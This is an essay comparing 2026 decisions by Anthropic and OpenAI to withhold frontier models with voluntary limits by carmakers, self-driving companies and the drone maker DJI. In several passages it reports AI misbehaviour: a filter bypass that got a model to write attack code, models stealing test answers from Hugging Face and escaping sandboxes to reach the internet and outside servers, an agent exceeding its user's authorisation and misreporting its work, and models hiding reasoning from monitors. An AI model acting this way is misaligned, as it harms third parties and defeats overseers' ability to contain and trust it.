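In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly held back their most capable models because of what the models could do. Customers would have paid for most of these models, so withholding them is a better test of commercial motives than refusing to help with biological weapons, which is help that hardly anyone wants to buy.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What customers went without |
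|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general sale | Any model of that strength from Anthropic, for nine weeks |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone | Fable 5, for 19 days |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on its Astra model and delays the wider release | Astra, until OpenAI sold it as GPT-6 Astra |
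| 25 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Nothing already on sale |
| Late September | OpenAI halts the roll-out of a model that missed its safety standard | That model |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses a pause in general release of new frontier models and delays training the next one | New models, while existing ones stay on sale |

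### How to tell the reasons apart

A company that holds a model back for any reason has an incentive to call the reason safety, so its announcement is weak evidence. It is more useful to look at when the limit began, which customers escaped it and what ended it. Six possible reasons lead us to expect different things:

| Possible reason | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Customers | The company fixes faults that hurt buyers and loosens limits that buyers complain about |
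| Lawsuits | The company is strictest where a victim could identify it and prove its part in the harm |
| Brand | The limit follows bad publicity, and the company advertises it |
| The company's own safety policy | The limit begins when a model reaches a level that the company named in advance |
| Government pressure | The limit follows an official order or threat and ends when officials agree |
| Shortage of computing power | The company rations by price or quantity, whatever the customer's purpose, and sells freely once it has the capacity |

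The reasons for withholding a model overlap. A company may have written its safety policy to win customers or avoid regulation, so showing that it followed the policy doesn't rule out a commercial reason. It may also obey a government because it is afraid of losing a market. A shortage of computing power is a commercial reason, but it doesn't limit danger for long, because the company will sell the dangerous capability as soon as it has enough computing power.

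### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. In the weeks before, it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. These organisations were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

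Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The full $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output, so Anthropic was giving away a good deal of computing power that it might have sold.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was justified this time. As evidence from outside Anthropic, he cited maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl, who had noticed that AI-written security reports, until recently mostly nonsense, were now often correct. He also found what appeared to be one of the flaws Anthropic described, in the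 operating system OpenBSD. The code was about 27 years old, and OpenBSD's maintainers had just repaired it.

A shortage of computing power may have made the decision easier. *The Day After Mythos*, a commentary on the episode, reports that Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he had bought computing power conservatively because he did not want to risk the company. Anthropic also seems to have rationed Fable 5, the later public version. In July it let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after a week they had to use separate credits. But a company that was only short of computing power could have sold Mythos Preview to the highest bidders, whereas Anthropic chose customers largely by whether they maintained software that many other people depend on.

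Some of these customers were also commercially valuable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and free credits are a common way to win large accounts. So limiting access cost Anthropic less than refusing everyone would have.

Fear of lawsuits probably mattered less, since victims would struggle to trace an attack to the model. After the announcement, though, Anthropic could hardly have claimed that it couldn't foresee people misusing an unrestricted version.

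### A public version after nine weeks

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It expected many other companies to have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had treated no existing safeguards as sufficient.

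Anthropic could release Fable 5 so quickly partly because it accepted safeguards that were strong but not very precise. It had described the difficulty as making them both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". When they triggered, in fewer than 5% of sessions, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch.

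Anthropic had forecast that no rival would catch up for months, so it did not drop the nine-week limit on Mythos-level coding and reasoning because a competitor was already selling an equivalent. It may have wanted the revenue, or to sell while it was still ahead. This was the expensive limit, because coding and reasoning are what most customers pay for.

Anthropic kept its limit on hacking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two November models as one model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while security and biomedical organisations have to apply for Mythos. The output price has fallen from $125 per million tokens for Mythos Preview to $50 in June and $40 in November. A profit-seeking company would make the same choice, because it sells what most customers want and blocks what few of them need. A company that cared only about safety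 would also make it, provided it trusted its filters.

Customers and the government then moved the limits in different directions. Anthropic had also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, to keep it from speeding up the creation of its own successors. Futurism reports that AI researchers accused the company of deliberately crippling its product, and that Anthropic quickly adjusted the policy because of the fierce backlash.

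On the evening of 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several security flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying such a standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

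Anthropic had a reasonable case that the bypass was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which stopped the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

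The ban took a product with hundreds of millions of potential users off the market for 19 days and ended with a stricter filter that paying customers had not asked for. No customer, court or newspaper had made Anthropic do anything comparable. The ban also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to be careful with later releases, because weak filters could now cost it weeks of sales.

### OpenAI and Astra

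OpenAI introduced Astra on 2 August with ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that five days later the company said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in the model. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delayed the wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

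"Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy from late 2023. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

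OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives the break-in at Hugging Face as a second reason. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. *OpenAI's Next-Generation Model Astra Project Changes Course* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Zhidx, explains that the models took the answers to their own test from Hugging Face's database.

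By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to sell, and its largest run was still on hold. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%, or roughly one more machine for every five running a monitored model.

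This fits OpenAI's own safety policy better than any other reason, because the company had named the level in advance and acted when a model came near it. But OpenAI began rewriting the policy while Astra was still unreleased. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, but because OpenAI can change them itself, they don't bind it as a law would.

Brand risk and lawsuits are also plausible reasons for the pause, which followed a very public incident with an identifiable victim. The Chinese newswire Cailian Press was more cynical in *OpenAI Announces Another Pause in Frontier Model Training* (2026), calling such announcements the latest fashion among American AI companies for showing off how capable their models are.

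OpenAI also had selfish reasons that didn't depend on the threat of lawsuits or bad press. A model that can escape from a test can damage the company's own systems, and one that steals the answers makes the test worthless. These reasons have very little to do with customers, but customers benefit when the company tries to protect itself.

The delay was short. OpenAI later sold the model as GPT-6 Astra, and by October Moonshot was comparing its own model with it. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been on sale since July, so OpenAI held Astra back while a strong competitor was taking customers. This is some evidence against the view that a company can't hold back a model once any rival has released one. However, Anthropic was blocking most hacking requests, so it was not selling the ability that worried OpenAI.

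### Two more stops in September

An OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run permanently. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and tested its defences by attacking them.

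IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its "safety case" had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The incident proved that assumption wrong, so here too the company was following its own rule. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI lost research time but no existing sales, because ChatGPT and the paid service for other businesses ran as usual.

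The same week, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model that fell short of the company's safety standard because it did not reliably stay within what the user had authorised or report accurately on what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this". He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

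His comparison also shows why the commercial reason for withholding a model is strongest in this case. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did endangers its own buyer, who may have given it access to private files and accounts. Even a company that cared only about money would have good reason to withhold it.

### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for them. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting the model to follow its users' intentions and human values). Johnson (2026) quotes him as calling such delays to release and internal use "costly" in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address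 security*.

Investors did not seem to think so. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier that month, and they rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought that careful releases would save the company from another ban or an expensive scandal. But there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that its next model was very strong. One morning's trading isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

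Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell during the pause. Customers had mostly complained that its filters blocked too much, so they probably did not ask for a pause. Government pressure is a more likely reason. Anthropic had already lost Fable 5 for 19 days over a narrow bypass, and AI had been a major issue in the November elections.

Staff are another possible reason. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Amodei uses recruitment to put pressure on rivals, which he calls "market-like forces". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies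 almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, Anthropic also has to keep its practices better than its rivals' or lose staff to them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some applicants name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. He also doubts Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record, which includes giving up revenue and parts of its lead, supports its strategy. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by events.

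Anthropic's restraint also depends on its competitors. Johnson reports that Amodei meant the pause to nudge other companies towards a larger halt, and that he suggested Anthropic would not stand by while they overtook it. One would expect this from a company that loses money by holding back alone. Amodei had written in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

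Both companies held models back at roughly the same level of hacking ability, within about four months of each other. This may reflect a shared commercial limit, or only shared beliefs, since both companies have written safety policies and chief executives who call for the industry to slow down. The same decision by a company less likely to share those beliefs, such as xAI, would be much stronger evidence of a commercial limit.

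### Models that nobody outside the company can buy

A company can still use a model it keeps off the market, and a model can hurt people during testing, before anyone has bought it. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Beijing Business Today describes three incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests. An outside tester had misconfigured the network, and Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, reached the real internet. They scanned public addresses and got into outside servers, and a malicious package ended up in a public library of Python software.

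Some of the models in these incidents were already on sale, but all of them were working for a developer or a tester at the time, so a limit on what customers can buy would not have prevented any of the incidents. Two affected companies did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them. A less honest developer could have kept quiet and avoided the lawsuits and the bad publicity.

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models much more powerful than those on sale, and were struggling to make them safe enough to sell (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 24 November). Some of these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some appeared to hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

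Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the best models for internal use instead of selling them. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Keeping a model internal can be very profitable. The model can help build its successor, which widens the company's lead, and competitors cannot study it or train on its answers. Mills reports that companies could also offer outsiders finished products for business or science instead of access to the model. A drug company, for example, might pay for a list of promising molecules without using the model that produced it. The developer would give up some sales of access but keep much of the income, and fewer customers, journalists and outside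 researchers would be able to notice when something goes wrong.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman had said in August that the industry would eventually need a common safety standard, and that OpenAI would act alone until there was one. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

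Anthropic has since put some limits on its own use of models. Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, although Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models in general. Customers have no direct reason to demand either measure and could not see whether Anthropic was following it. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may be better able to check, because Anthropic has given them access to its models similar to its employees' access.

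## What happened when carmakers limited speed and power?

Anthropic and OpenAI set their limits too recently for anyone to know whether such limits last. Carmakers have a longer record. Several times since the 1970s they have made cars slower or less powerful than they could have, although no law required it. Three of these limits have run long enough to judge:

| Limit | Level | Began | Main reason | State in 2026 |
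|---|---|---|---|---|
| German makers' top speed | 250 km/h (155 mph) | 1987, or perhaps earlier | To head off a speed limit on the autobahn | Still common, but some buyers can pay to raise it |
| Japanese makers' engine power | 276 horsepower, as advertised | 1989 | Road deaths and fear of a power race | Ended in 2004 |
| Volvo's top speed | 180 km/h (112 mph) | 2020 | Safety, on which Volvo has built its brand | In force |

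### Germany: a cap to prevent a law

Long stretches of Germany's autobahns have no speed limit, which benefits companies that sell fast cars. In 1987 BMW electronically limited its new 12-cylinder saloon, the 750i, to 250 km/h. According to European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters*, BMW wanted to defuse efforts by German politicians to limit autobahn speeds. Mercedes, Audi and others then adopted the same cap.

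The Truth About Cars' *German Speed Limits* and Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* instead date the deal to the 1970s, when they say the Green Party was pressing for speed limits. That can't be entirely right, because the party formed only in 1980. Carmakers may have reached some understanding before 1987, but the deal was informal, so there may be no document to settle the date.

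According to all three accounts, the companies gave up speeds that very few customers ever reached because they hoped to keep the open autobahn, which made their cars more attractive. They had a commercial motive for the cap, but it was aimed at politicians and customers hadn't asked for it. Germany still has no general speed limit. The cap may have helped, though the open autobahn is also very popular with drivers. The Truth About Cars reports that when the head of the federal environment agency proposed a 75 mph limit in the mid-2000s, the transport minister dismissed the idea almost at once.

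### Japan: a cap on the advertised figure

Japanese carmakers agreed to limit the speed of new cars in the mid-1970s. Police and the government were worried about street gangs who sped around on motorcycles and in cars, so the industry's trade association suggested that new cars cut off their fuel at 180 km/h (The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008)). By the late 1980s, more than 10,000 people a year were dying on Japan's roads. In 1989 the association asked carmakers to cap engine power too, at 280 metric horsepower (276 in British units). The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* points out that Nissan's new sports car, the Fairlady Z, had exactly that much power. Nissan therefore did not have to weaken the car to meet the limit.

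Companies then kept to the limit mainly in the power figures they advertised. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* gives estimates of 300 to more than 350 horsepower for successive versions of Nissan's Skyline GT-R, all officially within the limit. Mitsubishi rated one sports car at 276 horsepower in Japan and 320 in the United States, with no mechanical changes. The agreement also exempted the carmakers' own tuning divisions, one of which sold a 395-horsepower Skyline.

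Understating a car's power suited both the companies, which looked responsible, and the buyers, who got a faster car than advertised, but it did not make pedestrians safer. An AI developer that promises to hold back any model above a certain score on its own tests may be similarly tempted to report a score just below it.

By the early 2000s, European and American rivals were openly selling more powerful cars. In July 2004 the trade association's chairman, Itaru Koeda, called for an end to the agreement. According to The News Wheel, he said the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths. That claim is hard to take at face value because the industry wanted to end the limit, and deaths had been falling partly because cars now had airbags and better brakes.

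The agreement held on paper for 15 years. The first car to exceed the limit officially was the new Legend, a luxury saloon that Honda (2004) announced that October with 296 horsepower and a Japanese sales target of 500 a month. Other companies soon followed, and by 2007 Nissan was selling a GT-R with 473 horsepower, 71% above the old limit.

### Volvo: a cap to suit the brand

Volvo limited the speed of its cars on its own, without any government threatening it with a law. In 2019 it announced that it would cap all its new cars at 180 km/h, and the cap was in place by May 2020 (Volvo Cars' *Every Volvo model now comes with a 180kph speed limit* (2020)). It argued that above certain speeds neither safety equipment nor good road design can prevent severe injuries, and said it was prepared to lose customers.

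Volvo still limits its cars to 180 km/h. A specification sheet for the new electric EX60 lists that top speed for every version, including one with about 670 horsepower (Volvo Cars, 2026). That version accelerates to 100 km/h in 3.9 seconds, so Volvo continues to compete on power and acceleration.

Of the three limits, Volvo's is closest to what one would hope for from a market. Volvo's customers expect safety, so the cap was also good advertising, and it added very little to their travel time. In July 2020, 12 journalists drove a 458 km route, nearly all of it on autobahns, in capped cars and in otherwise identical ones that could reach 220 km/h. The uncapped cars finished four minutes sooner on average, according to Volvo Cars' *Capping Top Speed at 180 km/h Is "Exclusively an Emotional Discussion"* (2020). Volvo admitted that this was not a scientific study, but the result is plausible,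 because drivers can rarely stay at 200 km/h for long in traffic.

Renault announced the same cap for its Renault and Dacia cars in 2021. This is some evidence that the cap makes commercial sense even for a company less known for safety, although few of those cars could go much faster anyway.

### How drivers got their speed back

Porsche never joined the German agreement. By the mid-2000s its 239-horsepower Boxster could reach 256 km/h, so it could overtake much more expensive cars that were electronically limited to 250. One German car executive told European Rubber Journal that it was "ridiculous to have a high-performance car being passed by ungoverned six-cylinder vehicles." Customers who had paid to be the fastest on the road cared about the 6 km/h difference, even though it hardly affected their journeys.

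The other companies did not want to be blamed for ending the agreement or be the last to keep it, so they loosened the limit quietly. Audi sold a few cars capped at 280 km/h as a test, without public discussion. Mercedes raised the cap to 280 or 300 km/h on its AMG performance models for customers who asked. Executives at Lexus, Toyota's luxury brand, planned to drop the limit on two models but were waiting for Audi to go first.

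Removal of the cap later became a paid option. According to Jalopnik, BMW sells a Driver's Package that raises the top speed of its current M2 to 177 mph (285 km/h). This is a little like vetted access to an AI model, except that customers don't have to explain why they want the extra speed. Volvo was stricter. It delivered uncapped cars only for special uses such as police and rescue work, and said nobody could unlock an ordinary customer's car after delivery.

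Independent tuners offered ways around the limits. The German firm Heico Sportiv soon sold software that raised the limit on new Volvos by 30 to 70 km/h, which restored their old top speeds. Motor1's *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter* reports that some customers had threatened to cancel their orders over the cap. Similar changes to German cars cost a few hundred dollars. An industry analyst said in the mid-2000s that the German limit had "existed only on paper for years" because so many customers replaced their engine chips.

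Tuners could easily remove the limiters because the engines could already go faster. In this respect, a speed limiter is like a safeguard on a downloadable AI model. A smaller engine would have made the speed limit much more expensive to reverse. Most owners probably never touch the limiter, but the few who do are likely to be those who most want to drive at 250 km/h.

Even with the limiter on, a driver can go far faster than most laws allow. Japan's carmakers agreed to limit their cars to 180 km/h when the highest legal speed in the country was about 100 km/h. A car that crashes at 180 km/h has more than three times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 100 km/h. Volvo's cap is 50 km/h above the normal motorway limit in France or Italy. The companies all chose limits that lost them few sales and were well above the speeds at which fatal crashes usually happen.

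### Whose safety buyers pay for

Volvo's success suggests that customers pay for safety in cars. Economists have also measured the effects of features that protect the buyer but endanger others. Extra weight is one such feature, because when two cars collide, the people in the lighter one fare worse.

*Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) uses police reports of more than ten million accidents in eight American states between 1989 and 2008. The reports often included vehicle identification numbers, which the researchers used to work out the vehicles' weights. The paper estimates how the chance of a death in the struck vehicle changed with the weight of the vehicle that hit it, holding constant the struck vehicle's own weight and many details of the drivers and the crash.

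An extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) in the striking vehicle raised the chance of a death in the struck one by 40% to 50%. If a type of collision normally killed someone in the struck car 1 time in 1,000, the extra weight would raise that to about 1.5 times in 1,000. It also protected the heavier vehicle's occupants by roughly the same amount, so it mostly moved the danger from one car to the other.

In an earlier version of the study, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) tested whether weight looks more dangerous than it is because aggressive drivers prefer heavy cars. In collisions between vehicles of equal weight, deaths were no more common when both were heavy, which suggests that drivers of heavy cars do not tend to have worse crashes. The researchers also used differences in the number of occupants, which change a vehicle's weight but not its model, and got similar results.

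The study estimates the total cost to other people at $136 billion a year, or $586 per vehicle. Buyers have almost no reason to consider this cost. Drivers are liable only if they were negligent, and few could pay full compensation for a death. When the study came out, 44 states required $25,000 or less of insurance for each injured person, while the government valued a life at $5.8 million in its calculations. People also buy heavy vehicles for the space, so the study can't show how much they would pay for safety alone. But it is good evidence that a market can make a product safer for its buyers and more dangerous for everybody else.

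### Did the safest self-driving company win?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to develop much as earlier technologies did, are more hopeful about self-driving cars. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares four companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was more aggressive and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as test drivers. Waymo now leads the business, while Cruise has closed and Uber has sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was one cause of these outcomes.

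They are probably right, but customers had little to do with it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests, and about a week later the state's governor suspended its permission to resume them. Uber didn't sell its self-driving unit until December 2020, when the pandemic had cut its income and it was trying to stop losing money.

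Regulators played a bigger part in Cruise's decline. In August 2023 California let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October a car with a human driver hit a woman in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, partly because officials said the company had not shown them all of its video of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

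Neither victim was a customer. Some passengers might have abandoned Cruise after the crash, but the state took its cars off the road before anyone could find out how many. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation small but helpful, but also say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. Both can be true if regulators seldom act but companies know that they might. In that case, though, the market was rewarding companies for keeping their licences, and it is hard to say what it would have rewarded in a state that didn't require them.

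Waymo has continued to prosper, raising $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion. Safety is only one possible explanation for its success, since Waymo also started earlier than the others and had a rich parent company that could wait years for a profit. It has had safety problems too. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses, which was already under federal investigation.

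### Tesla and the juries

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems steer and brake, but a human driver has to supervise them, so American states don't require Tesla to get the permits that a driverless taxi needs. Instead, the main checks on Tesla have been customers, lawsuits and federal defect investigations.

In August 2025, a Miami jury returned the largest verdict so far. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot had reached down for a phone he had dropped, and his Tesla hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car with her boyfriend, and badly injured him. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to *Tesla Settles Lawsuit over Fatal 2023 Autopilot Crash* (2026), from the Chinese technology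 site ITHome.

The case offers some hope that liability will protect people other than a company's customers. The victims had bought nothing from Tesla, and they were harmed by a careless driver using its car, much as a hospital might be harmed by a criminal using a developer's AI. But the driver, unlike the criminal, was not trying to hurt anyone, and nobody doubted which company had made the car. It may be harder to establish which company's AI a criminal used.

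Tesla has since settled other cases before a jury could hear them. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). That crash had also led to a federal defect investigation (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*). In September Tesla settled a suit over the death of a driver whose Tesla hit a parked fire engine (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead.

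Some of the remaining claims will be harder to win. In June 2026 a family in Katy, Texas, sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that had crashed into their home and killed a 76-year-old woman (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

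These cases have cost Tesla money, but there is little sign that they have made it limit its systems. The Miami award equals about 0.25% of Tesla's 2024 revenue. ITHome puts all pending claims at up to $14.5 billion, which would hurt Tesla much more, although plaintiffs rarely get everything they ask for. In December 2025, four months after a jury punished Tesla over a driver who reached for his phone, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Full Self-Driving would let drivers send text messages, depending on the traffic. Investors didn't seem to mind the risk. When Waymo was worth $126 billion, Tesla was worth more than $1 trillion, though much of that was for its other businesses.

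Plaintiffs had complained for years about the name "Autopilot", but Tesla responded more quickly to a regulator. In December 2025 California threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars because its marketing exaggerated what its driver-assistance systems could do. Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there, and the state dropped the suspension in February 2026.

Tesla's system also lets drivers break the speed limit. Software that can steer a car through a city can generally keep to the posted limit, so Tesla could offer a far more precise cap than Volvo's 180 km/h. But many customers like to drive slightly over the limit, and a car that kept to it would annoy them every day. After Full Self-Driving reached Europe in 2026, Sweden urged the European Union not to approve it across the bloc unless Tesla stopped it from exceeding posted limits, according to InsideEVs'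 *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*.

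## What happened when drone makers limited their products?

The same small drone can film a wedding or drop a grenade. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker, kept voluntary limits on its drones for more than a decade.

Frank Wang founded DJI in Shenzhen in 2006. As the drone researcher Faine Greenwood explains in WBUR's *Are Chinese commercial drones a threat to national security?* (2025), small drones originated with model helicopter hobbyists, not the military. DJI succeeded by selling a drone that a beginner could fly straight out of the box. By 2025 it had about 70% of the world market and 75% of the American one. With so few strong rivals, DJI should have found it easier than most companies to keep a limit on its products.

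### A fence in the software

Geofencing is software that stops a drone from flying in forbidden areas. The drone works out its position from satellite signals and compares it with a stored map. Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* (2025) describes how DJI's version worked. The drone would not take off inside a restricted zone, such as an airport or a prison. If it reached the edge of a zone in flight, it slowed down and hovered. If it got inside, it landed by itself, and the pilot could only steer it sideways on the way down.

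DJI introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when there were few rules for consumer drones, and says it wanted to keep customers from accidentally entering restricted airspace. It tightened the system after a government employee crashed a DJI drone on the White House grounds in January 2015. Within two days, the company announced an update that blocked flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015). Owners could refuse the update and would miss only some new features.

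The industry was also concerned about regulation. Leswing (2015) quotes a hope that geofencing would persuade lawmakers to "hold off on draconian legislation". After several near misses at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport that summer, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed a law requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America. The bill stalled, but Leswing thought this might not matter because the industry seemed ready to solve the problem itself. Germany's carmakers had similarly capped their cars' top speeds in the hope of avoiding regulation.

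The lack of a law requiring no-fly zones mattered to DJI, because such a law would have bound its competitors too. French and American drone makers never added no-fly zones of their own.

### Complaints from people with permission to fly

In January 2025, DJI replaced its restricted zones in the United States with warnings (DJI, 2025). The pilot now sees an alert in the app and decides whether to fly. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

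Many of the complaints about the old system came from people who were allowed to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has an automatic service that can approve a flight near an airport at once. A pilot with that approval still had to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for a review. DJI says businesses lost work and public safety agencies were delayed as a result. Its head of global policy, Adam Welsh, said that firefighters helping in a neighbouring area could lose "precious minutes or hours", according to Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones* (2025). Reviewing applications also cost DJI money, and The Verge's *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying* (2025) reports that the company would save on staff by dropping the zones.

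Welsh argued that the block was easy to disable and so "was never going to stop a bad actor". He is probably right, but much of the danger near airports comes from careless pilots, who are unlikely to disable it. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, warned that the change could matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules. DJI also says the system was always educational and never meant for enforcement, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that it prevented drones from taking off.

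DJI's best argument for removing the zones was that the law had caught up with drones. Since early 2024 the FAA has enforced Remote ID, a rule requiring most drones to broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. But four days before DJI removed the zones, one of its smallest models hit an aeroplane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and damaged its wing. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) points out that owners of drones under 250 grams can switch Remote ID off, and the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means. Geofencing hadn't prevented the crash either. A drone has to be online before the flight to learn about a temporary restriction, such as one around a fire.

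DJI was also facing a possible American ban on its new models, so it had good reason to want political goodwill. Yet it dropped geofencing, a safety feature that officials might have valued. Perhaps it no longer expected much credit for the feature, since lawmakers were mainly worried about Chinese spying. By 2025, geofencing annoyed professional customers and cost DJI money, regulators had chosen other tools, and rivals had never adopted it, so a purely commercial company would have dropped it too.

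### Airports since the change

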